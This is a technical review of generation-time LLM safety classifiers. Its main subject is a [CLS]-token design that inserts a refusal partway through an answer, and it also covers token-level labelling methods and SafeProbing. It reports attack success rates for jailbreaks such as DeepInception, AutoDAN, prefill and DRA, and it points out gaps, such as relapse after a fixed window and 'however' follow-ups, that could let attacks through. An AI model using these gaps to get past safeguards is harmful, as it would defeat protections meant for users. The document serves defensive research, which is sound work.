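The mask also prevents attention from carrying the safety signal to the first word of the answer, here "Mix". The model predicts that word from its state at the last query token, "bread", which cannot attend to [CLS]. Attention can still carry the signal to later words such as "flour". The first word can depend on the signal only if the system acts on the classifier's verdict directly.

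### How much the classifier weighs in the loss

Each stage adds a classification loss to the usual language-model loss:

$$L_{\text{pretraining}} = L_{\text{lm}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{cls}}, \qquad L_{\text{fine-tuning}} = L_{\text{sft}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{cls}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Li and Kim set $\lambda_1$ to 0.01 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.1 or 0.01.

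If the language loss is 2.0 and the classification loss is 0.7, setting $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ gives a total of $2.0 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 2.07$, about 3% of which comes from classification. With $\lambda_2 = 0.01$, that share is about 0.3%. A classifier that gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7, since $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. So even a classifier that has learned nothing adds little to the total, and its share shrinks as it improves.

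The head can learn faster than that 3% suggests. Its weights affect only $L_{\text{cls}}$, so the language loss adds nothing to their gradients. Common optimisers such as Adam also divide each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size, which largely cancels the constant factor $\lambda$ for the head's weights. The small coefficient matters mainly for the weights that both tasks share.

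One of Li and Kim's checks suggests that the shared weights' effect on refusals changed little. Without the [CLS] token in its input, their fine-tuned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 1.15% of the direct requests in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful queries. A model with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data had the same rate. On HEx-PHI, the rates were 3.03% and 3.33%, respectively. The extra protection therefore depends on [CLS] being present at run time.

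The starting weights of a new head also need care. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a separate guard model with a linear safety head on the final hidden state of a small Qwen model. Each state has 1,024 entries with a root-mean-square size of about 4.2. Drawing the head's weights at random with the usual standard deviation of 0.02 would give logits with a standard deviation of about $0.02 \times 4.2 \times \sqrt{1024} \approx 2.7$, so the untrained head would give many confident but meaningless verdicts. The developers instead set the head's weights to zero, so that training starts at a loss of exactly $\ln 2$. Anyone who attaches a head to a pretrained model can do the same. If the head shares weights with a language model, starting at zero also avoids sending large, arbitrary gradients into those shared weights at the start of training.

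### Data and settings

For pretraining, Li and Kim used Wikipedia text for three epochs, with at most 1,024 tokens per example. The labels came from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. To protect the model's abilities, they would have preferred to train it to reproduce the original model's logits, but their machine lacked the memory.

All the malicious queries in the 29,600 fine-tuning examples come from ALERT, a safety benchmark. The benign queries come from two instruction sets: all of LIMA, which is small and carefully chosen, and a sample of the larger Alpaca. Li and Kim replaced Alpaca's answers with the original model's own, which makes fine-tuning less likely to change how the model writes.

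| Setting | Llama-2-7B (base model) | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (aligned) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining stage | Yes | No |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |
| Fine-tuning epochs | 15 | 8 |
| Batch size | 72 | 72 |
| Maximum length | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Updates (computed from the above) | about 6,200 | about 3,300 |

Li and Kim ran all of this on one machine with three Nvidia A6000 graphics cards. A small laboratory could therefore use the method, but the limited hardware kept them from testing models above 10 billion parameters.

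As with Feng and colleagues' safety bit, the malicious and benign queries come from different sources, so the classifier can reduce its loss by learning how ALERT's prompts are phrased. Low attack success rates on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, whose prompts come from other sources, show that it learned more than that. But those benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so they don't test whether the classifier also flags harmless queries with alarming words. Adding harmless training queries on dangerous subjects, written in the same style as the malicious ones, would make phrasing much less useful for telling the two apart.

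### Is the pretraining stage worth it?

Li and Kim removed the pretraining stage and tested the model again on direct requests, prefill attacks and two kinds of jailbreak prompt. The attack success rate rose slightly. They conclude that a developer can add the classifier during alignment and still get competitive results.

They attribute the small benefit to noisy labels. Llama Guard 3 tends to flag harmless text that contains sensitive words, and the compressed version that labelled the data has a false positive rate of 4.0% and a recall of 92.5% on English chat answers. When harmful text is rare, false flags at that rate can outnumber correct ones. If 1% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages were harmful, for example, the guard would correctly flag about 93 of the 100 harmful passages and wrongly flag 396 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about four in five "harmful" labels would be wrong. The 1% is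 hypothetical, and the error rates for encyclopedia articles may differ from those for chat answers. Still, the explanation is believable. The choice of text may have contributed as much as the guard's errors, because an encyclopedia contains few examples of harmful text.

The Mistral results also suggest that pretraining is optional. With fine-tuning alone, the system cut the AutoDAN jailbreak's success rate on Mistral from 76.5% to 2.9%. It was less effective against DeepInception, an attack that uses nested requests, whose success rate fell from 82% to 10%. The rate was 2% for the Llama model that had both stages. The lack of pretraining might explain some of that difference, but the two models also started from different levels of safety and trained at different learning rates. A developer with a limited budget would do better to spend it on fine-tuning data than on pretraining.

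### Trained on queries, used on answers

The fine-tuning mask creates a mismatch between training and use. In fine-tuning, [CLS] attends only to queries, but during generation, after a benign first verdict, it attends only to a short stretch of the latest answer tokens. An appendix to the paper describes the classifier as learning whether an "input-output pair" is safe, but the mask hides the output during fine-tuning. The pretraining stage exposes [CLS] to text other than queries, but with the noisy labels just described, and Mistral did not go through that stage.

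Hiding the answers from [CLS] was sensible with these training examples, because the answer to every malicious query is a refusal. If [CLS] could attend to the answer, the word "Sorry" would reveal the label, and the classifier would learn to classify refusals as malicious. Changing the mask to let [CLS] see the answers, without also changing the data, would probably make the classifier worse.

The mismatch is also limited because an answer token's internal state already contains information from the query. [CLS] can therefore pick up some of the context even when it attends to only a few answer tokens. In one attack that Li and Kim trace step by step, the classifier's first verdict is benign, but it detects the attack at step 42, so what it learned from queries carries over to answers at least some of the time.

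A classifier trained on queries is likely to make errors in both directions when it checks answers. It may miss harmful instructions, because malicious queries are mostly requests, while harmful answers consist of statements, lists and half-finished sentences. It may also flag a harmless answer that explains why something is illegal, since that answer uses much the same vocabulary as a malicious query. A threshold that works for queries may be wrong for answers. A mistaken benign verdict could also reinforce itself, because answer tokens attend to [CLS] and their states can carry traces of that verdict back to [CLS] at the next re-check.

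Two of Li and Kim's results fit this worry. For most direct attacks the benign probability was close to zero, but under DeepInception it wavered around 0.5 throughout the answer. They attribute this to concealed intent, but unfamiliar input would have the same effect. When they let [CLS] attend to the latest 20 answer tokens instead of 10, DeepInception's success rate rose from 6% to 16%. The extra context should have helped a classifier that had learned to judge answers. They suggest that the longer stretch makes the classifier less sensitive to the newest tokens, which may fully explain the increase.

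The strong results on prefill attacks provide little evidence about the mismatch. The harmful query is visible in those attacks, so the classifier can flag it in its first verdict, before judging any part of an answer on its own.

A direct test would force the first verdict to "benign" and run the same attacks, so that only the later re-checks could stop them. It should also include harmless answers to harmful queries, such as refusals and safety advice, to count false alarms. Repeating the test with a second copy of the classifier, trained on stretches of answers, would show how much the re-checks improve when the training text matches the text being checked.

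### Labelling an unfinished answer

Training the classifier on partial answers requires labels for them, but most safety datasets label only the finished answer. For example, a dataset might label a 100-token answer "unsafe" when the first harmful detail appears at token 40. It is then unclear what the classifier should learn from the first 10 tokens.

The easiest way to label each token is to copy the label of the whole answer, but a classifier trained on copied labels learns that even "the" is unsafe when it occurs in an unsafe answer. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) starts with copied labels and corrects them during training. Its classifier is a small network that takes a chat model's last-layer state at each token and returns the probability that the text so far is unsafe.

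To correct this, the method keeps one average state, called a prototype, for each class. It updates the prototypes with the tokens that the classifier is most confident about. A token's similarity to the two prototypes gives a score $s$ for each class, and the token's label $Y$ moves toward that score:

$$Y \leftarrow \sigma Y + (1-\sigma)\, s.$$

If "the" starts with an unsafe label of 1 and has an unsafe score of 0.2, then with $\sigma = 0.5$ its new label is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. Because early prototypes are unreliable, the labels stay fixed for the first 2,000 steps, and $\sigma$ starts at 0.98 and falls to 0.5. The total loss, $L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{res}} + \lambda L_{\text{token}}$, also includes ordinary whole-text losses at the last token of the prompt and of the response.

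Xuan and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over public benchmarks.

| Training labels | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text plus corrected token labels | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Whole text only | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Whole text plus copied, uncorrected token labels | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| Token labels only | 73.7 | 77.6 |

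Uncorrected token labels gave slightly worse results than no token labels. These differences are small, and elsewhere the paper reports the same score for Llama-3.1-8B on prompts, 78.1, but a lower one on answers, 79.7. The differences would need repeated runs to confirm them before anyone relied on them.

The token-level verdicts of Xuan and colleagues' classifier have been tested only on a small sample. Two people labelled 2,694 tokens from 30 conversations, and the classifier reached an F1 of 84.7% and an accuracy of 78.0%. Of those tokens, 1,745 were unsafe, so a classifier that called every token unsafe would have had an F1 of 78.6% and an accuracy of 64.8%. Their classifier did better than that, but by less than the 84.7% alone suggests.

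The training data is more useful to a [CLS] developer than the scores. It comes from WildGuardTrain, a public dataset that labels prompts and answers separately. Of its 37,976 pairs, 12,946 combine an unsafe prompt with a safe answer, and these examples would stop a classifier from treating a refusal as malicious. Only 27 pairs combine a safe prompt with an unsafe answer, so a classifier would get very little training in detecting harm that the prompt doesn't hint at.

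Another approach takes more computation and finds the token at which the answer turns unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an automatic procedure for this. At each position, the developers sample several continuations of the answer so far. If enough of these are unsafe, another language model judges only the answer so far, with instructions not to guess what follows. The developers find the first token at which both checks give an unsafe result, and label that token and all later ones unsafe. The second check is necessary because a model may produce harmful continuations even after harmless words. In the 100-token example, most continuations from token 10 might be harmful, but the judge would still classify the text up to that point as safe. If both checks first give an unsafe result at token 40, the first 39 tokens are labelled safe and the other 61 unsafe.

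This labelling suits a system that stops at the first unsafe token, but it is less suited to Li and Kim's design. A re-check in that design may cover only ten recent tokens, which may be harmless even if earlier ones were harmful. Labels for such a classifier should describe the tokens it can attend to.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead uses sampled continuations to train a linear head to forecast risk. The head could then give token 10 a high score because harm is likely to follow, and the system could stop before the harmful detail appears. The score partly reflects the tendencies of whichever model wrote the continuations, so another model might need different labels for the same words. Sampling also takes a lot of compute for long answers, so the developers label the opening densely and later positions more sparsely. This leaves less training signal for harm that emerges late, the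 case Li and Kim care about most.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduces FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt–answer pairs whose tokens are labelled by heuristics, which takes less computation than sampling. Before labelling, the researchers collected 14,064 harmful and 29,564 benign answers. All the benign answers and 8,338 of the harmful ones came from WildGuard. The remaining harmful answers, about 41%, came from an uncensored model used to enlarge the set. A classifier trained on this mixture could learn to recognise that model's style, the same problem that makes the prefill results of *Any-Depth Alignment* hard to interpret.

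*NExT-Guard* (2026) uses no token labels, on the grounds that labelling every token is impractical in fields such as law and medicine, where the line between safe and unsafe is subtle. It compares safe and unsafe examples to find dimensions of a guard model's internal representations that track risk, then monitors those dimensions as each token arrives. How well this works is limited by the risk information the guard model already has.

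Labelling whole sentences is a reasonable compromise. *SentGuard* (2026) cuts conversations off at sentence boundaries and labels each partial answer. Its classifier is trained first on complete conversations and then on the partial ones, which resemble the text it will classify in use. Better labels cannot remove every error, because a chemistry lesson and a recipe for poison may share their first two sentences. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that a classifier working during generation lacks the words still to come, and links this to false alarms on sensitive but harmless text and to weaker protection against jailbreaks.

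A developer could combine these ideas with the [CLS] design by adding a third kind of training batch. In these batches, [CLS] would attend to a short stretch of an answer. As in pretraining, no other token would attend to [CLS], so its information could not leak to them. The stretches would come from harmful answers, harmless answers on sensitive subjects, and refusals of malicious queries, with the refusals labelled benign. The existing fine-tuning batches would still train the model to use the [CLS] signal when generating answer tokens.

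## Re-checking the answer and inserting a refusal

Li and Kim use the trained [CLS] token's safety verdict in two ways while the model generates an answer. First, answer tokens attend to the [CLS] state, which can steer the model towards a refusal without outside intervention. Second, if the benign probability stays below a threshold, the system writes the first words of a refusal into the answer. Window rules set which tokens the classifier reads at each re-check, and a trigger rule sets how many malicious verdicts are needed to interrupt the answer.

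### The generation loop

The loop has five settings. Three are window sizes, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, which Li and Kim set to 10 tokens each. The fourth, $\tau$, is the number of consecutive malicious verdicts that trigger a refusal partway through an answer, and it was at most 3 in their main experiments. The fifth is the threshold on the benign probability, here 0.5. If the classifier re-checks after every token (checking less often takes less compute), generation runs as follows.

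1. Before the answer begins, run [CLS] on the query.
2. If the benign probability is below 0.5, open the answer with the guiding phrase, "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because", and let the model continue from there. At later re-checks, [CLS] attends to the query and the first $r_1$ tokens of the answer.
3. If the benign probability is 0.5 or more, let the model start its answer. After each new token, run [CLS] on the latest $r_2$ answer tokens only.
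4. If the verdict changes from benign to malicious at step $S$, record $S$ as the transition point. From the next re-check on, [CLS] attends to the tokens from $S - r_2$ to $S + r_3$, as far as the answer has got.
5. If malicious verdicts continue until there are $\tau$ in a row, append the guiding phrase to the answer and let the model continue.
6. If a verdict returns to benign, reset the count and go back to reading the latest $r_2$ tokens.

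When the first verdict is malicious, the window keeps the query, which contains the evidence, and adds only the opening of the answer. After a benign first verdict, the system drops the query, because Li and Kim want the classifier to concentrate on what the model has just written, in a context short enough for it to judge accurately. Short windows also save computation. Dropping the query also helps against disguised requests, since a query that got past the classifier once would probably get past it again, and if it stayed in the window it could keep biasing later verdicts towards benign.

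The window around a transition point guards against a different mistake. A single alarming word can push the benign probability below the threshold even when the words after it show that the passage is harmless. The left edge of the window therefore stops moving while the right edge takes in new tokens, so the classifier can judge the word together with the text on both sides of it.

In every window, [CLS] skips tokens that carry no information about the request, such as padding, the start-of-text marker and the standard instructions placed around every query.

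Anyone implementing this has to settle two details. The first is what to read when the answer is still shorter than ten tokens. Li and Kim describe the window in one attack as covering the last ten tokens from step 1 onwards, which suggests that the end of the query supplies the missing tokens. The second is where to insert the guiding phrase. They write that it goes in "at the point of transition", which could mean deleting whatever the model has written since $S$, or adding the phrase after the verdict that completes the run. With $\tau = 3$ the two readings differ by only two tokens, and the steps above follow the simpler one, which deletes nothing.

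### Attention alone, or an immediate halt

Li and Kim considered two simpler designs and rejected both. In one, the system ignores the verdict and relies on answer tokens attending to [CLS]. This influence builds up gradually, so a developer can't control when the model switches to a refusal or be sure that it will. Disguised attacks also often leave the benign probability near 0.5, and an ambiguous [CLS] state provides little guidance for predicting the next token, whereas a threshold still produces a definite decision.

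In the other design, the system stops at the first verdict of "malicious" and returns a fixed apology. This is easy to build, but one mistaken verdict ends a harmless answer, and the user never learns why.

The case against halting treats when to intervene and how to intervene as one choice. A system could wait for three malicious verdicts and then halt, which would deal with the stray verdict without any guiding phrase. Halting also ensures that the model writes nothing further, and the probe variant of *Any-Depth Alignment* stops answers this way. Continuing with a refusal is mainly useful for giving an explanation, so an operator who doesn't need one has less reason to let the model go on writing.

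The guiding phrase ends with "because", so the model has to give a reason. Li and Kim compare this to chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning. They expect that giving a reason will make the model less likely to reverse its decision, and that a readable justification will reduce the risk of mistaken verdicts. The first expectation is plausible, but they report no test of the phrase with and without "because".

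The second is harder to accept. A model that has just written "I cannot fulfill your request because" will supply a reason whether or not a good one exists. If the classifier wrongly flags a question about killing a Python process, the model will probably write a fluent paragraph on why the question is dangerous. A person reading the paragraph might notice the mistake, but the loop doesn't use the reason once the model has written it.

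### A trace with invented numbers

Suppose a user asks for a scene in which an old burglar teaches his nephew the trade. The model begins, "Tom poured the tea and told his nephew that years of burglary had cost him everything. First, you force the window with". If we count each word as one token and ignore punctuation, this is 22 tokens. All three window sizes are 10, $\tau$ is 3, the threshold is 0.5, and the benign probabilities are made up.

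| Re-check | Newest word | Tokens read | Benign probability | Malicious verdicts in a row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | query | 0.81 | 0 | The answer starts |
| 11 | of | 2–11 | 0.72 | 0 | The answer continues |
| 12 | burglary | 3–12 | 0.44 | 1 | Transition point, $S = 12$ |
| 13 | had | 2–13 | 0.47 | 2 | The answer continues |
| 14 | cost | 2–14 | 0.61 | 0 | The count resets |
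| 19 | force | 10–19 | 0.55 | 0 | The answer continues |
| 20 | the | 11–20 | 0.46 | 1 | New transition point, $S = 20$ |
| 21 | window | 10–21 | 0.31 | 2 | The answer continues |
| 22 | with | 10–22 | 0.22 | 3 | The guiding phrase goes in |

At re-check 12, the word "burglary" triggers a false alarm. The window then keeps starting at token 2, and by re-check 14 it contains enough of the sentence for the classifier to return a benign verdict. With $\tau = 1$ or $\tau = 2$, the system would have refused because of the false alarm, before the model had written anything objectionable.

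At re-check 20, the scene has begun to turn into instructions. The classifier returns a malicious verdict three times in a row, and the system appends the guiding phrase after "with". Its seven words become tokens 23 to 29, and the model then writes token 30, the first word of its reason. By then the window covers tokens 10 to 30 and has stopped growing.

With a lower threshold of 0.4, the values 0.44 and 0.47 would count as benign, so the false alarm would disappear. The real alarm would start at re-check 21 instead of 20, and the phrase would go in after re-check 23 at the earliest, one token later than before.

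If the first benign probability had been 0.30, the system would have opened the answer with the guiding phrase, because $\tau$ applies only to verdicts after a benign start. An isolated false alarm in the middle of an answer doesn't trigger the phrase, but a false alarm about the query does, even if the answer would have been harmless.

### The text before the refusal stays

The guiding phrase changes only the text that comes after it, so the earlier text stays in the answer. In one of Li and Kim's examples, a nested prompt asks the Mistral model for a story about using a phone to stalk someone. The answer introduces a "super evil doctor who is using", and the refusal starts mid-sentence, right after those words. In another example, which combines the nested prompt with a prefill attack, the answer still begins with the supplied "Sure, here is", followed by the set-up of the story and then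 the refusal. Every refusal they print opens with the same misspelling, "fullfill", as expected if a program inserts a fixed string.

Li and Kim classify both answers as safe, and the text before each refusal is harmless, but the loop does not guarantee this. With $\tau = 3$, the system cannot interrupt until the model has written at least two more tokens after the first malicious verdict, and the classifier may need several harmful tokens before it returns that verdict. A dozen tokens are enough to reveal a password or the name of a chemical, though too few for a useful guide to stalking.

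Li and Kim measure the delay with a new metric, the wake-up step, which is the average position in the answer at which the model recognises an attack and stops complying. It complements the ASR because two systems can stop the same share of attacks even though one lets through far more text first. The definition does not specify how to count attacks that the model never recognises. If each is counted at the full length of the answer, a few of them can largely determine the average.

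### What keeps the refusal going

A refusal that starts partway through an answer has to continue to the end, even though the compliant text before it makes the model more likely to resume complying. The guiding phrase helps because it becomes context for every later word. Qi and colleagues found that, for nearly all harmful requests, starting the answer with a stock apology kept even base models from complying. Their test did not measure whether a phrase inserted mid-answer can overcome the text the model has already written.

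*Any-Depth Alignment* provides some evidence that a few inserted tokens can work deep in an answer, since the assistant header restored the refusal signal at any point in generation. The comparison is imperfect because the model can still continue the harmful answer after a header, whereas the guiding phrase has already started the refusal. That should make the phrase more useful on weakly aligned models. It also removes a safeguard, because when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, the phrase starts a refusal even if the model would have kept answering.

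The window also helps keep the refusal in force because it stops moving. If [CLS] kept reading the latest ten tokens, the window would soon contain only apology and explanation, and the verdict might return to benign. Later answer tokens would then attend to a [CLS] state that marks the text as safe. Anchoring the window at the transition point keeps the harmful passage in the classifier's input. Once the answer has passed $S + r_3$, each re-check processes the same tokens with the same cached keys and values, so it returns the same verdict. A malicious first verdict has a similar effect, since the window ends up fixed on the query and the first ten tokens of the answer, most of which are the guiding phrase.

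The drawback of this stability is that the classifier cannot detect anything the model writes after the window has filled. In Li and Kim's prefill example, the model refuses, then offers an alternative and writes another layered science-fiction story, this time about scientists and the risks of a new technology. The story is harmless, but it returns to the format of the attack in text that a fixed window would not cover. If it had drifted into instructions, the verdict could not have changed in response, and the trigger rule does not provide for a second refusal while the verdict remains malicious.

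The system would detect a relapse only if the verdict first returned to benign, which would set the window moving again. This could happen because the last eight tokens of the final window in the trace above belong to the refusal, and they might raise the benign probability. It is odd that the classifier resumes checking only after it has stopped flagging the earlier harm, especially since Li and Kim object to recovery training because harm can recur in an answer. A builder could close the gap by running a separate re-check on the newest tokens after each refusal and halting the answer if the harm comes back, though this would take some extra computation.

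Attention to [CLS] is the remaining possible explanation for why a refusal persists. Li and Kim plotted the attention weights over 100 steps of one attack, which the classifier detected at step 42. The weight from each new token to [CLS] was consistently high until that step, then gradually fell.

The fall suggests that [CLS] matters most for starting the refusal, and that the refusal's own words then keep it going, because a model tends to continue a response the way it began. The guiding phrase uses this tendency to keep the model refusing. If so, continued protection depends less on the safety signal than the design implies, and a prompt that makes the model follow each refusal with "however" could still get around the defense.

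A plot of one attack can't settle the matter. An attention weight is the share of a token's value vector that enters the sum, so a small weight on a large vector can still have a strong effect. The high weights before step 42 may also reflect [CLS]'s position at the start of the input, since language models often give a large weight to the first token regardless of its content. A plot of a harmless answer of the same length would help to separate these possibilities.

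### Removing parts of the system

Li and Kim tested the window rules and the guiding phrase by removing each in turn. Without the window rules, [CLS] attended to the whole query and everything generated so far. Without the guiding phrase, the re-checks continued but the system inserted no words, so they could affect the answer only through attention. Removing either part clearly raised the attack success rate.

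Removing the phrase amounts to using the attention-only design, so this result supports the decision to reject that design. There is no equivalent test of the immediate halt. The closest is $\tau = 1$, which reacts at the first malicious verdict but still lets the model write an explanation.

The result for the window rules is harder to generalise. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* uses the entire answer and caught nearly every harmful one in that paper's tests, so a safety classifier doesn't necessarily work better when it uses less of the answer. That probe was trained on partial answers of many lengths, whereas the [CLS] classifier was fine-tuned on queries, and a long mixture of query and answer is unlike anything in its fine-tuning data. Short windows may compensate for that mismatch. The test also removed all the window rules together, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

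Li and Kim separately tested whether attention to [CLS] has any effect of its own. They switched off the guiding phrase and asked the model a harmless question about learning to cook. At the tenth step, they inserted a sentence into the answer that introduced instructions for killing a person instead. They then let the model continue under three conditions, always taking the most probable token to remove randomness.

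| Attention from answer tokens to [CLS] | How the answer continued |
|---|---|
| Off | With harmful content |
| Normal | With less harm, but without an adequate refusal |
| Raised above normal | With a refusal and a safe reply |

The ordering is consistent with [CLS] passing a safety signal to the answer. It also confirms that attention alone is weak, since the normal setting, which the system uses, did not produce a proper refusal.

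The evidence is still thin, because Li and Kim show the outcome for only one question and one injected sentence. Also, answer tokens could always attend to [CLS] during fine-tuning, so the disruption of switching that attention off might itself cause some of the harmful output. A better control would leave attention on and replace the [CLS] state with one computed from harmless text. If the model then continued with harmful content, the content of the signal would have to be responsible. Raising the attention to [CLS] during harmless answers would be just as informative, because it would show whether the extra attention makes the model refuse things it shouldn't.

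### Choosing the threshold

Li and Kim tuned the settings on the Llama model using DeepInception, the nested-story attack. This was the only benchmark on which their system did worse than a model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. DeepInception is a sensible choice for tuning because it keeps the benign probability near the decision boundary, whereas almost any threshold would catch most direct requests.

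| Threshold | ASR | Wake-up step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 220.8 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 79.0 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 35.6 |
| 0.4 | 14% | 20.6 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 12.8 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the verdict changes only if the classifier assigns "malicious" a probability above 90%. It rarely does so for a nested story, and two thirds of the attacks succeed. Most of the drop in the success rate comes from raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2.

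Between 0.2 and 0.3, the ASR barely changes, but the wake-up step falls from 79 tokens to 36. An operator who looked only at the ASR would see little reason to prefer 0.3, even though the system interrupts much earlier at that value.

Both measures were still improving at 0.5, the highest threshold tested, so the table does not show which threshold is best. A higher one would probably stop more attacks, but it would also flag more harmless text. Every prompt in this test is an attack, so the figures do not measure how often harmless text is flagged.

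### How many malicious verdicts to wait for

With the threshold at 0.5 and all windows at 10 tokens, Li and Kim varied $\tau$.

| $\tau$ | ASR | Wake-up step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6% | 9.6 |
| 3 | 6% | 12.8 |
| 4 | 14% | 19.3 |
| 5 | 14% | 21.7 |

Waiting longer lets more attacks through. If verdicts stayed malicious once they had changed, raising $\tau$ by one would delay the wake-up step by one token. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds more than three tokens, and more failures can't explain the difference because the ASR is the same at both values. The verdict must often have returned to benign before the run of malicious verdicts was complete, restarting the count.

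The classifier's uncertainty therefore makes the delay caused by $\tau$ longer than it looks. A second and third malicious verdict would follow almost immediately under a direct attack, but under a disguised one, each return to benign resets the count. A builder could try a more forgiving trigger, such as three malicious verdicts out of the last five, or a threshold on the average of recent probabilities. Either would tolerate one stray malicious verdict without letting one stray benign verdict cancel the alarm.

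Li and Kim's main results table gives an ASR of 2% for the Llama model on DeepInception, but the tuning results in their appendix give 6% at $\tau = 3$, and 2% only at $\tau = 1$. The main experiments used a $\tau$ of "at most 3", so the simplest explanation is that the 2% in the main table comes from $\tau = 1$. If so, it was measured on a system that interrupts at the first malicious verdict, without the delay that is meant to be the design's advantage over an immediate halt.

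Chance could also account for the gap. All the DeepInception rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit a set of 50 prompts. If there were 50, a rate of 2% is one successful attack and 6% is three. Li and Kim sampled answers with some randomness, which could change the results for a few prompts in either direction, although they report almost no variation between rounds. Until someone repeats the test and states $\tau$, 6% is the safer figure to quote for the three-verdict design.

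The small number of prompts also affects the other comparisons. With 50 prompts, an observed rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 17%, and an observed rate of 14% with about 6% to 27%. These ranges overlap heavily, so the difference between $\tau = 3$ and $\tau = 4$ might be due to chance, but the fall from 66% to 6% across the thresholds is far too large for chance to explain.

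### Which window sizes matter

The size of the moving window, $r_2$, affected both the ASR and the wake-up step. The ASR was 6% with a window of 10 tokens, 16% with 20 and 14% with 30, while the wake-up step rose from 12.8 to 16.0 to 24.3. A wider window dilutes new evidence, because four harmful tokens make up 40% of a 10-token window but about 13% of a 30-token one. The 10-token window did best and was the shortest Li and Kim tested, so an even shorter one might do better.

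A narrow window has its own weakness, because it can miss harm that is spread across an answer. In one of Li and Kim's failed cases, the Mistral model was asked for a nested story about mail fraud and wrote several layers in which characters discuss a fake letter, a fake identity and a search for the doctor's address. Li and Kim class the answer as harmful, but the system never interrupted it. Most of the answer resembles an ordinary plot summary when read ten tokens at a time. A short window captures the combined harm only to the extent that each token's internal state carries information from earlier in the text.

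The ASR stayed at 6% and the wake-up step at 12.82 whether $r_1$ and $r_3$ were set to 10, 20 or 30 tokens. Li and Kim suggest that these windows still help to prevent hasty refusals by giving the classifier more context. A simpler explanation for the identical numbers is that, under the loop's rules, $r_1$ takes effect only after a malicious first verdict, when the guiding phrase is already in the answer, so it cannot prevent or delay that refusal.

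Much the same applies to $r_3$. With a re-check after every token and $\tau = 3$, the system either inserts the phrase at step $S + 2$ or returns to the moving window before then, so the decision is the same whether the window's right edge lies at $S + 10$ or $S + 30$. Very small values would matter, however. With $r_3 = 0$, the window would take in no new tokens after the transition, so later verdicts would not depend on anything the model had written since.

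The value of $r_3$ also matters when re-checks are further apart. If the system re-checks every ten tokens and $r_3$ is 10, the three consecutive verdicts fall at $S$, $S + 10$ and $S + 20$, but the window ends at $S + 10$. The third verdict would use the same tokens as the second and only repeat it. For all three verdicts to be informative on that schedule, $r_3$ must be at least 20.

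## Other ways to act on a safety score during generation

When its safety score crosses a threshold, a system can do other things besides insert a guiding phrase. It can end the answer, reject a single word, make some words less likely, switch to different weights, or delete a passage and rewrite it. These responses differ in how much harmful text the user may already have seen and in how much harm a false alarm does. Some are also still vulnerable to shallow alignment, because they rely on the model to find a safe continuation.

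### Stopping the answer

A jailbroken model sometimes ends a harmful answer with a warning that the advice is illegal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, took this as a sign that the model still registers harm while it writes. Their method, SafeProbing, appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the text so far and measures how well the words "illegal and unethical" would fit next. If $d$ is that phrase, $s$ the appended opening, $x$ the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ the answer so far, the score is the average loss

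$$L = -\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_i \log p(d_i \mid x, y_{\le t}, s, d_{<i}).$$

A low loss means that the model assigns the warning a relatively high probability. As soon as the loss falls below 2.0, or a typical probability of about 14% per token, the system stops generating and returns a fixed refusal.

The system re-checks the answer at a random 20% of generation steps rather than waiting until the end. In one printed example, the prompt asks for a guide to identity theft. The loss falls from 4.37 after the introduction to 0.16 after the first technique, then rises to 5.29 after a closing paragraph about helping organisations protect themselves, so a single check at the end would have let the answer through. The word "this" in the appended phrase seems to refer mainly to the latest passage, so a harmless ending can mask harmful content earlier in the answer.

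Attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show the same effect. The table covers three jailbreaks, each applied to the AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard 3 judging the answers.

| When the system re-checks | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.3% | 79.6% | 94.4% |
| Once, after the whole answer | 71.2% | 66.9% | 38.5% |
| At 5% of steps | 6.9% | 18.5% | 6.7% |
| At 20% of steps | 4.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |

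The timing mattered less for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, where a single check at the end brought the three rates down to between 9% and 24%. Re-checks at 20% of steps cut the average rate over seven jailbreaks from 69.0% to 4.9% on Qwen and from 87.7% to 1.8% on Mistral. DRA, a jailbreak that disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it, was harder to stop on other models. On a second set of harmful requests, it still succeeded 25% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 31% on Qwen3-8B and 39% on GLM-4-9B.

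These figures come from a scorer with some extra training. Zhao and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's weights fixed and learns small matrices to add to them. The training squeezes the loss into a number between 0 and 1,

$$f(L) = \frac{2}{1+e^{\beta L}},$$

and pushes that number towards 1 for harmful answers and 0 for harmless ones. The curve is nearly flat at high losses, so training soon leaves clearly harmless examples alone. There were only 900 labelled examples, including 100 refusals labelled harmless. The adapted copy only scores the text, while the original model writes the answer.

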